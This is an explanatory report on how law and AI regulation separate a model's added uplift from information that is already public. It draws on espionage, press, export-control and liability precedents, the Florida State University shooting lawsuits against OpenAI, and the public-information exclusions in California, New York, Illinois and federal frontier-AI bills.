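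People disagree about how much Anthropic changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from within the company, says that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post objected that the policy had read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have stated the condition directly. The commenter has a point, since a company that warns it may change its policy has made a stronger promise than one whose policy already depends on its competitors.

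Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored Senate Bill 1047, also criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter article by thezvi, reports that Amodei replied by listing steps Anthropic had taken, including very strict biology filters and a delay to Mythos. Since then, OpenAI has paused some internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Both companies accepted these further delays without a guarantee that competitors would do the same. These decisions show that developers will sometimes act alone, but a delay of several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping for as long as a competitor remains careless.

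The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest if the competitor's model is open-weight and at least as capable, because attackers can use it indefinitely. It is much weaker if the model is hosted, because the competitor could still improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Attackers could then switch to any company that had relaxed its safeguards in the meantime. A company also benefits commercially from concluding that a competitor's safeguards are poor, so outsiders should check the evidence before the company relaxes its own.

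### One developer or all of them

Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one model without safeguards. If nine developers release their models without safeguards, the tenth can do the same without adding any risk. This is equally true of each of the other nine. Yet if all ten had added effective safeguards, the attacker would have got no help from any of the models.

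We can write this as a comparison between two quantities. Let *R*(*k*) be the risk when *k* of the ten developers release models without safeguards.

- One developer, who takes the other nine as given, compares *R*(10) with *R*(9). The difference is zero.
- A regulator who can bind all ten compares *R*(10) with *R*(0). The difference is all the risk that the models add.

The same facts can therefore justify one developer in relaxing its safeguards and a regulator in requiring safeguards from everyone. It would be a mistake for the regulator to accept each developer's argument that its own model makes no difference. In practice, a tenth model might add a little risk, for example because an attacker could use it to check the others' answers, but the increase would still be much smaller than *R*(10) − *R*(0).

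Anthropic's proposals partly follow this reasoning. Mathur reports that Amodei wants a law that requires tests and lets regulators block the training, internal use or commercial release of models with unacceptable risks. Such a law would remove much of the disadvantage a careful company suffers when it acts alone.

No national regulator can bind every developer, however. If nine of the ten developers are American and the tenth publishes its parameters from another country, an American law can reduce *k* only to 1, and the attacker still has a model. Anthropic therefore recommends that countries harmonise their rules. Without that, a national law would mostly delay dangerous help until foreign open-weight models catch up. Models that people have already downloaded would stay in the baseline under any future law.

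A regulator therefore needs to make two comparisons. To find out whether AI has created a danger serious enough to justify a law, it should compare current models with tools that don't use AI. To find out whether safeguards on models would help, it should compare what attackers can get now with what they could still get if all the developers it can regulate complied.

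## How has the law treated dangerous information that was already public?

Long before chatbots existed, judges and legislators had to decide what restricting public information could still achieve, and they haven't settled on one answer. Some have asked only whether the facts were already in print. Others have considered how easily people could find the facts, why someone passed them on, or what readers could do with them once someone had compiled them.

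### Compilations of public facts

Around the start of the Second World War, Edmund Heine compiled reports on the American aircraft industry and sent them to Germany. He took his facts from magazines, technical catalogues, letters to manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair. In United States v. Heine (1945), a federal appeals court overturned his espionage conviction. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the armed forces had never kept these facts secret, and that anyone willing to "find, sift and collate" them could have had them.

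Heine did for Germany roughly what the laboratory assistant does when it combines three published papers, and the court held that this was not espionage. But Judge Hand was interpreting the espionage statute, not setting a constitutional limit, so Congress could try to write a law that covers such work.

The Supreme Court took a different view of compilation in Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of a man's criminal record. His family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Records of arrests and convictions are mostly public but scattered among courthouses and police stations. The Court let the FBI withhold the summary to protect the man's privacy. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search across the country and a computerised summary in one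 place. It called the protection that scattered records give people "practical obscurity".

That is the difference between availability and accessibility, and it undermines any claim that compiling public facts can never do new harm. The case gives much less support to restricting models, because it concerned only whether the government had to hand over its own file. The journalists remained free to visit every courthouse and publish what they found. Three months later, in Florida Star v. B.J.F., the Court overturned a damages award against a newspaper that had printed the name of a sexual assault victim. A reporter had copied the name from a report the sheriff's department had left in its press room.

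Executive Order 13526, from 2009, also lets American officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none reveals alone. The three papers fit this description almost exactly. But the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes most published biology.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the American government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources, interviews and factory tours. The government replied that the article contained secrets. It also claimed that it could censor public information that would cause immediate and irreparable harm "when drawn together, synthesized and collated".

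In United States v. Progressive, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against the magazine. He found that its article included vital concepts that weren't public, so his decision didn't rest only on the government's broader claim that it could restrict public information too. His reasoning about the harm was close to an estimate of uplift. He didn't think anyone would build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster by steering it away from dead ends. When the magazine argued that the information was easy to get, Warren answered that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb more than 25 years after the first American test.

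No appeals court ruled on the injunction. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from another amateur that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November.

Warren's point about speed applies well to models, which may save an attacker time even when they reveal nothing secret. His ban would be harder to apply to them. He could read Morland's article before banning it, but a chatbot's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, so a judge would have to ban a whole subject. Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, an unusual statute that restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen, and American law has nothing similar for biology.

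The government gave up once the information had spread, but judges don't always accept that as a reason to stop restricting it. In 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although many other websites already offered it. He thought excusing the magazine would create "all the wrong incentives", since everyone who broke the law could point to everyone else. Each of the ten developers in the earlier example could make the same excuse by saying that its model added nothing to the other nine.

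An appeals court upheld Kaplan's order in 2001. It held that computer code is a form of speech, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code makes a machine do. This reasoning fits a model that breaks into a computer much better than one that explains a paper. It might also fit a model's parameters, which are useful mainly because a computer can run them.

### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

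The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of 1999 limited access to public information without making it secret. Chemical plants had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how far a worst-case accident could spread and how many people lived within that distance. The agency had planned to put this information online, but security officials feared that terrorists would search it for the deadliest targets.

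The act required officials to assess how much internet publication would increase the risk of terrorism, and how much public access would encourage plants to become safer. Under the rules they adopted in 2000, people can read the worst-case information on paper in at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Readers must show identification and may take notes but not make photocopies. Each person may read about up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country, as well as sites near their home or workplace.

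About 15,000 sites had filed plans. At ten a month, one person would need 125 years to read them all, but a resident can still find out about a nearby plant in an afternoon.

The developer of a hosted model could add a similar limit to staged access by capping how many questions about dangerous subjects each verified customer may ask. The cap would probably protect less than the reading rooms do. The reading rooms prevent people from comparing thousands of plants but do little to stop someone who has already chosen one, and a person who wants a model's help with a weapon may likewise need only a few good answers.

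The act also has a gap. If a plant publishes its own worst-case information without restriction, much as a developer publishes the weights of an open model, the federal limits on sharing that information no longer apply.

### The teacher's intent and the reader's possession

Whether speech is a crime under another American law from 1999 depends on the speaker's purpose. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), it is a crime to teach people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, intending that someone use this knowledge for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give such instruction or information to a particular person while knowing that they plan such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

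Congress knew that much of this information was public. At its request, the Department of Justice had studied the subject and reported in 1997 that a quick search of the Library of Congress had found at least 50 publications largely about making bombs. The statute contains no exception for material already in a library. A terrorist's instructor can therefore commit a crime by teaching from a library book, even though a chemistry teacher could legally give the same lesson from it.

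A chatbot can also give both lessons, but it is hard to say whose intent would count. The law doesn't treat a model as a person who can commit a crime, and the model's developer usually neither wants users to build bombs nor knows which of them plan to. The statute would come closest to covering a developer whose staff had read a conversation, realised the user was planning an attack, and let the lessons continue. It would almost never cover someone who publishes an open-weight model for millions of strangers.

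Britain goes further by punishing people for keeping or reading dangerous information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism". Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online, and the maximum sentence is now 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned an attack, but a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is a defence.

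Material can fall under section 58 even if anyone can find it. In R v Brown (2011), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had gathered weapons manuals and similar material from the internet and sold it on discs. But the House of Lords had held in R v G (2009) that the offence doesn't cover everyday information, such as a university's opening hours, just because a terrorist could use it. The information must by its nature call for an explanation, as a recipe for explosives would.

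Someone in Britain who saves a chatbot's instructions for a bomb could presumably commit this offence, however little the chatbot added to a web search, because Section 58 does not require uplift. It is less clear whether a company possesses a "record" of the instructions if its model can write them but nobody has yet asked it to. American legislators would find it hard to copy the offence, because the First Amendment's protection of speech also gives people considerable freedom to read.

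### Export controls and published information

The US Export Administration Regulations require licences to send some kinds of technology abroad, but they generally don't apply to unclassified technology that somebody has published. Information counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. An exporter can therefore send a foreign customer a public paper about a controlled machine without a licence, even if the paper would be very useful.

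This rule is easy to apply, since an exporter only has to find the source. It also protects ordinary science. If a legislature applied the rule to models, however, legality would depend on where the facts came from, regardless of what the model did with them. The three papers would all be allowed, and so might an answer that explained how to combine them.

The separate rules for military exports avoid this problem for services. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, Americans generally need approval to train or assist foreigners in designing or using military equipment, even if all the information the Americans rely on is public. A retired engineer may send a foreign army a published textbook on missiles, but needs approval to coach its engineers through it.

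The regulations already distinguish public information from expert help based on it. A model that troubleshoots a user's experiment is more like an expert helper than a textbook. But the rules on military services were written for people and companies that know whom they are helping and with what. A developer whose model answers millions of questions a day would need a way to identify the few conversations in which the model gives this kind of help.

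### RAND's test for maps

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies took some maps and other geographical information off their websites. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), Baker and colleagues at RAND developed a test for such decisions. Their test is the closest precedent for an official test of public information. They examined 629 federal datasets describing important sites such as power plants, dams and pipelines.

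| RAND's question | Finding for the 629 datasets | Equivalent question about a model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would an attacker find it useful? | Fewer than 6% seemed useful | Does it help with a step that holds attackers back? |
| Is it unique? | Fewer than 1% seemed both useful and unique | Could the same attacker get equivalent help elsewhere? |
| What would restricting it cost? | Often a lot, though hard to put a figure on | How many legitimate users would lose help they need? |

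At most 37 datasets looked useful to an attacker, and at most six of those were hard to replace. RAND found none that were essential to an attacker. Attackers can choose among many targets, and they can often learn more from visiting a site or reading a trade journal than from a federal map. In 2005 a federal committee on geographic data issued guidelines for agencies based on similar questions. Under these guidelines, agencies should consider changing the sensitive part of a dataset before restricting the whole dataset.

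The questions about how useful information is to an attacker, and what others would lose if it were restricted, are fairly easy to apply to models. An official could decide that a chatbot should explain how vaccines work, even though an attacker might find the explanation useful, because so many other people need it. Filters also fit the guidelines' preference for small changes, because they can block a few answers and leave the rest of the model alone.

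Uniqueness is harder to judge for a model. RAND could look for another source of the same map, but a model might explain a public fact in a way that no other source does. An official who looked only for the fact would find it in a library and conclude that the model had added nothing. Whether the model adds anything also depends on who the attacker is.

If uniqueness is judged one publisher at a time, every publisher of a map can also escape restriction because the others publish it too, as with the ten developers. RAND's test therefore works better if a single official considers all copies of the map together.

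The biggest difference between a dataset and a model is that a dataset has fixed contents. RAND could examine 629 datasets and count the results, but nobody can list every answer a model might give. Officials would have to test a model with a sample of questions, and might miss the ones that produce dangerous answers.

### The Florida State University lawsuits

Courts in Florida now have to decide how the law treats a chatbot that provides information that was already public. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the two people killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. The student accused of the shooting has pleaded not guilty.

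According to Engadget's *OpenAI sued by spouse of FSU shooting victim* (2026), Joshi alleges that ChatGPT identified the guns the accused man later used and told him how to use them. The accused man also allegedly asked when the student union was busiest. PBS reports that the shooting took place near the union just before lunchtime on a weekday.

OpenAI has again publicly defended its answers as factual and widely available online. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, raises the question of how else the man could have got the information. It adds that his questions need not have raised alarms. For example, someone afraid of school shootings might well ask what would happen after one.

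OpenAI seems to be right about uplift on the question of when the union is busy, because students can see for themselves when people eat lunch. But much of Joshi's case doesn't depend on whether any one answer was hard to find. She alleges that the man discussed loneliness, suicide, extremist politics, earlier school shootings and guns over several months, including on the day of the attack. She argues that OpenAI should have recognised the combination as a warning. PBS reports that the suit faults OpenAI for not building in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate.

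The public origin of the answers is no defense to that claim, just as it would not excuse a human accomplice. The claim depends on whether anyone read the messages. A person who reads each message as it arrives can connect them, but a company whose computers answer hundreds of millions of people may have no employee who has seen any of the messages.

OpenAI's legal defence therefore does not rely only on the information having been public. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn. American law does not generally require people to prevent a stranger's crime. Many states make an exception for therapists whose patients threaten someone, but nobody yet knows whether courts will treat a chatbot company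 similarly.

In October, Joshi responded that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Other victims have also sued, including one whose suit was reported in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). A week after Joshi's response, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three related suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

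News4JAX (2026) reports that Joshi also expects OpenAI to invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. Her lawyers argue that it doesn't apply because OpenAI created and trained the model that wrote the answers. As in the dispute about public sources, the question is whether the developer is more like a search engine, which passes on what others have written, or an author, who writes something new.

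The court has not yet settled these questions. On 25 November OpenAI asked it to dismiss several amended suits, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

### Florida's own cases

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has pursued OpenAI separately. He is conducting a criminal investigation into whether the company was a "principal" to the shooting, which under Florida law would make it as liable as if it had committed the crime itself. In June he also filed a civil suit, which NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* calls the first by a state over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings. The complaint accuses OpenAI of aiding mass shooters and of marketing ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers. It also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

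The claim about aiding shooters faces an obstacle in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). The family of a man killed by the Islamic State had sued social media companies for letting the group use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had offered the same service to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack. OpenAI can make the same argument about ChatGPT. Florida can answer that the social media companies carried other people's messages, whereas ChatGPT wrote its own replies to the user's questions. The ruling also concerned a federal statute, so Florida's courts could interpret state law differently.

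In September Uthmeier asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). This is a drastic remedy for the harm at issue. The complaints about the shooting concern how a product responded to one user, and OpenAI could address that by changing its monitoring. An order against new models would leave the existing ChatGPT in use.

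### Speech that helps criminals

If ChatGPT's answers count as speech, the First Amendment limits how lawsuits and statutes can restrict them. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh examined speech that makes crimes easier to commit, whether or not the speaker intends that. Much of it, such as chemistry textbooks, detective novels and news reports about weak locks, also has lawful uses. Volokh argued that the Constitution should generally protect such speech, but that legislatures could restrict three kinds: speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime, speech with almost no lawful use, and speech that helps with extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

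Chatbots fit awkwardly into this scheme. A chatbot answers one person in private, as an accomplice might, but its developer offers it to everybody, as a publisher would. The exception for speech to a few people requires knowledge, which OpenAI denies having had. The answers at issue in Florida also have many lawful uses, and a shooting is not on the scale of a biological attack. By contrast, a detailed answer about making a pandemic virus could fall under the exception for extraordinary harm even if the speaker had no criminal purpose. These are Volokh's proposals, and the Supreme Court hasn't adopted them.

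Courts have occasionally held a publisher responsible for instructions. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a manual from Paladin Enterprises, and the victims' families sued. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin conceded that it had known and intended that criminals would use the book. In Rice v. Paladin (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment didn't bar the suit, because the book gave detailed instructions for murder and the publisher meant to help murderers. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book.

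The decision shows that publishing instructions doesn't automatically give them First Amendment protection. But other defendants are unlikely to concede intent, as Paladin did. Joshi says OpenAI was careless and put commercial success before safety, which is different from intending the shooting. Without intent, according to AEI, a conservative think tank, treating chatbot output as protected speech would probably defeat most such claims. The exception would be output that met the Supreme Court's test for incitement, which requires that the speaker intend to produce imminent lawless action and be likely to succeed.

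### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

Plaintiffs can avoid some of these problems if they persuade a court that a chatbot is a defective product, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free speech group FIRE, argues that this doctrine is meant for physical objects, such as a book binding that injures a reader, rather than for the ideas in the book. Its main example is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), in which two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable.

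FIRE warns that if developers are liable whenever advice leads to harm, they will stop their models from discussing whole subjects. Unlike a newspaper, which can check each sentence before printing it, a developer can't check everything its model will say. Users might then lose help with ordinary tasks, such as choosing cleaning chemicals or repairing a roof.

The court in Winter allowed for exceptions, though. It noted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. In one of the chart cases, Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981), Jeppesen had turned public government data about airport approaches into charts that pilots could understand at a glance. The numbers on one chart were correct, but the court upheld a finding that its misleading graphics made it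 defective and had contributed to a crash.

Jeppesen was therefore liable for the way it presented accurate public data, which suggests that a developer can't always escape liability by pointing to its sources. But Jeppesen's chart misled pilots who were using it for its proper purpose. If ChatGPT told a murderer the right time to find a crowd, it gave him the accurate answer he wanted, so Joshi needs a different defect, such as a failure to stop the conversation or alert a person.

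In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a similar theory go forward in Garcia v. Character Technologies. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son used chatbots on Character.AI and died by suicide. The law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company compared its chatbots to characters in video games. Courts have often protected games. FIRE gives the example of a suit that blamed a suicide on Dungeons & Dragons. The suit failed because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas.

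Conway wasn't ready to extend that protection to chatbots. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, but found that it hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the ruling a "punt" because she didn't decide whether chatbot output is speech.

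FIRE opposed Conway's reasoning in a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the case settled before a higher court could resolve the question. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that courts should protect AI output even after tragic deaths, as the Supreme Court has protected other disturbing speech. It also says AI companies should work tirelessly to prevent such deaths.

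The listener's rights are probably the best basis for protecting a chatbot's answers. A student who asks about the history of school shootings has an interest in reading the reply, even if the machine that wrote it has no opinions to express. A rule that made OpenAI refuse such questions would restrict the student as well as the company. The argument is weaker when a model acts. FIRE itself accepts that the First Amendment may apply differently to an agent that does things than to a system that provides information.

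Courts have been more willing to let people sue over false statements. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator who says Google's AI invented sexual assaults and criminal convictions. Reason's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that under Delaware's rules a claim only has to be conceivable to survive at this stage. The case helps Joshi a little, because the judge let a company be sued over what its AI wrote. But defamation requires a false statement, and OpenAI argues in Florida that its answers were true.

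### Orders about one user, and laws about expert help

A court can also act against a particular user. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to cut off a man's access to ChatGPT for three weeks, after a woman sought protection from him in Doe v. OpenAI. Reason's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asks whether a court could cut off someone's Gmail account in the same way, and points out that the man couldn't defend his own right to speak because he wasn't a party to the case. Such an order does leave everyone else's access alone, and it doesn't require the judge to decide which facts are too dangerous to share. But someone has to identify a dangerous user first, and the order can't work for an open-weight model.

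Legislators may have more room to restrict information about catastrophic weapons than the Florida plaintiffs had. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on knowingly giving foreign terrorist organisations "material support", even when the support consists of speech. The statute covers training in a specific skill, "as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice based on specialised knowledge. It therefore doesn't matter whether a trainer's lessons come from a public textbook.

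The distinction between general facts and help in applying them fits a model's answers well. But the Court stressed that the ban applied only to people who knowingly worked with or for the listed groups, and that independent speech on the same subjects remained legal. A developer rarely knows that its user belongs to such a group. A statute covering unwitting help would have to impose duties on developers before anyone knows who the attacker is. The Court has never decided how far a legislature may go in requiring a company to withhold lawful answers from the public because an unidentified user might be an attacker.

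## How do AI laws separate uplift from availability?

American laws on frontier models mainly require developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish how they manage them and report serious incidents. They do not require developers to withhold lawful answers. Their definitions of catastrophic risk also exclude some public information. A developer has no duty to assess the risk from a model's answer that falls under this exclusion, however useful the answer might be to an attacker.

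The exclusions are short, and no court or regulator seems to have interpreted them yet. The interpretations below are this report's own, and a judge could reach different ones.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The text of California's Senate Bill 53 is in a database of AI laws, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

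- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition then leaves out any risk from information that the public can already get in a similar form elsewhere.

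New York and Illinois have copied both the definition and the exclusion, New York in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a bill that replaced the version passed in 2025, and Illinois in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) confirmed in July that SB 315 had become law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the law's exclusions as the same as those in the other two states.

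The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign must consider whether a model makes an attack easier or more harmful, and the code has no exclusion for public information.

| Text | Help with weapons that counts | Public information it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
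| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Causing or materially enabling the creation or use of a weapon that results in mass casualties | Information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model |
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended, and Illinois SB 315 | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon | Information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model |
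| The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill | "Assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a weapon, including a cyber weapon | The same as the state laws |
| EU Code of Practice | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the harm they can do | None |

### How the exclusion entered SB 53

SB 53 did not at first have the exclusion for public information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, lists the bill's definitions without that exception. A catastrophic risk then had to involve a "dangerous capability", which included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

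The exclusion was in the bill by 5 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly's vote, lists it among the recent amendments. In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Other changes included dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

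The exclusion was therefore part of a political compromise, though it isn't clear who asked for it. Both September analyses quote a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups welcomed the recent amendments in general terms, but the quoted passages don't mention the exclusion. SB 1047 had contained a similar clause the year before.

The committee gave a more principled reason for the definition as a whole. It quoted Bommasani and colleagues' advice to focus on marginal risk, and said that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can synthesise the information and guide the user through the work. This suggests that legislators saw synthesis as a danger the law should cover. California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, so a regulator could cite this one. But the passage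 doesn't mention the exclusion, and a developer could answer that the wording of the law matters more than a committee's example.

The clause reached New York through negotiations over the RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act unless she could replace its whole text with California's. The compromise used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions. When Hochul signed the original act, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislators would rewrite it in the new year. She signed the replacement in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

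Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. Developers can therefore prepare one set of documents, but a clause California added to satisfy a bill's opponents now applies in three states, along with any flaws it has.

### Whose access, in what form and from what source?

The texts differ in ways that matter more than they first appear to.

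| Question | SB 1047 | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access counts? | An ordinary person's | The public's | The public's | Malicious actors' |
| What form must the public version take? | Any form that is reasonably accessible | A substantially similar one | A substantially similar one for information, any form for assistance | The form matters only if it affects how hard an attack is |
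| Which other sources count? | Anything except a covered model or a derivative of one | Anything except a foundation model | The same for information, with no stated limit for assistance | The Code has no fixed list |
| What does public availability excuse? | Information | Information | Information and assistance | Nothing automatically |
| Who must prove it? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated in the definition | The developer must justify its assessment |

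Suppose the only public source for a model's answer is an old thesis, in Finnish, in one university's library. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that an ordinary person didn't have reasonable access to it. The thesis might still meet the state laws' requirement that the information be publicly accessible, since the library may be open to all. But those laws also require the public version to be in a substantially similar form, and a court would have to decide whether a clear English explanation is similar enough to a technical thesis in Finnish.

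SB 1047's wording therefore concerns how easily a person could find the information, while the state laws mostly concern how closely the public version resembles the model's answer. A complete set of instructions that only a specialist could find would be more likely to count as public under the state laws, and facts that anyone could find, but only in pieces, under SB 1047.

Courts also use the phrase "substantially similar" in copyright law to decide whether one work copies another. They compare how the two works express their ideas, which would be a poor guide here. Two cake recipes may differ only in oven temperature, yet one burns every cake, while two recipes with no sentence in common may produce the same cake. Comparing what a reader could do with each version would make more sense, but the laws refer to form, so a developer could reasonably object to that reading.

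The state laws also cover expert-level *assistance* but exclude *information*. Courts often assume that legislators who choose different words mean different things, which suggests that the exclusion doesn't excuse everything a helpful expert might do with public facts. But a chatbot's assistance consists entirely of text, and a developer could argue that all of this text is information.

The state laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software, but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The same list's exclusion for public information has no such condition, so it seems able to apply even when the model's answer was essential to an attack.

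### Five test cases

In the following cases, the subject is dangerous and the user might cause a disaster large enough to fall under each law. "Covered" means that the model's help could contribute to a catastrophic risk or, in the EU, a systemic risk.

| What the model provides | SB 1047 | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage from a textbook | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
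| One tailored answer that combines forty scattered papers | Unclear | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered if it makes an attack significantly easier |
| Repeated troubleshooting of the user's failures | Unclear | Probably covered if expert-level | Covered unless similar help is public | Covered if it makes an attack significantly easier |
| An answer available only from another model | Not covered if anyone can get it from a small enough model | Covered if expert-level | Possibly not covered | Depends on the baseline |
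| An answer that a model produced and someone later posted online | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not covered | Depends on the baseline |

The textbook passage clearly falls under the American exclusions, because an ordinary person can buy or borrow the book and read the same text. The EU Code has no such exclusion, but repeating the passage would rarely make an attack much easier. It might do so for someone who would never have found the book, a possibility the American exclusions don't account for.

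The forty papers raise the dispute that divided the courts in the cases of Edmund Heine and the FBI's criminal records. A court that considered each fact separately would find every one in a library and might exclude the whole answer, while a court that considered the answer as a whole would find nothing similar in print. The second reading fits the state laws better, because they compare the form of the information as well as its content. It also fits the California committee's example of a model that synthesises information.

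SB 1047 is harder to apply to the papers because each of them might be reasonably accessible even though the set isn't. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of finding any particular paper and needs all forty. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding them all is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

That is about 1.5%. Real searches aren't independent, since one paper often cites another, but the example shows how a collection can be much less accessible than any of its parts.

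Troubleshooting shows the difference between information and assistance. Suppose a user describes a failed experiment, the model suggests a cause, and the user tries again and reports back ten times. Each reply might resemble a sentence in some laboratory manual, but the user couldn't have learned from any manual which sentence applied to each failure. The assistance as a whole therefore isn't available in a similar form.

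The state laws require the assistance to be expert-level, but a patient technician could give much of the help a novice needs with failed experiments. A series of ordinary replies might also help the novice more than a single expert answer, and a court could judge the level of the whole series or of each reply. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it has no expert-level requirement. However, a developer could argue that such assistance is already public because online forums or commercial services also help people with failed experiments.

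The texts differ most when the only other source is another model. SB 1047 excluded only covered models and their derivatives as public sources. An open-weight model trained below the thresholds would have counted, so a developer could have used it to show that its own model's answer was public. The state laws don't allow this because they exclude foundation models, and a small model can still be one. But they might accept a specialised scientific tool if it is too narrow to meet their definition of a foundation model.

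The FRONTIER Act uses two baselines. Its exclusion for information ignores what foundation models provide, as the state laws do. But its requirement that assistance not be publicly available doesn't specify a source. If an attacker can get the same help from a free chatbot or an open-weight model, a developer could argue that the assistance is publicly available and doesn't count. Every developer could then excuse its own model by pointing to another developer's, as in the earlier example of ten developers.

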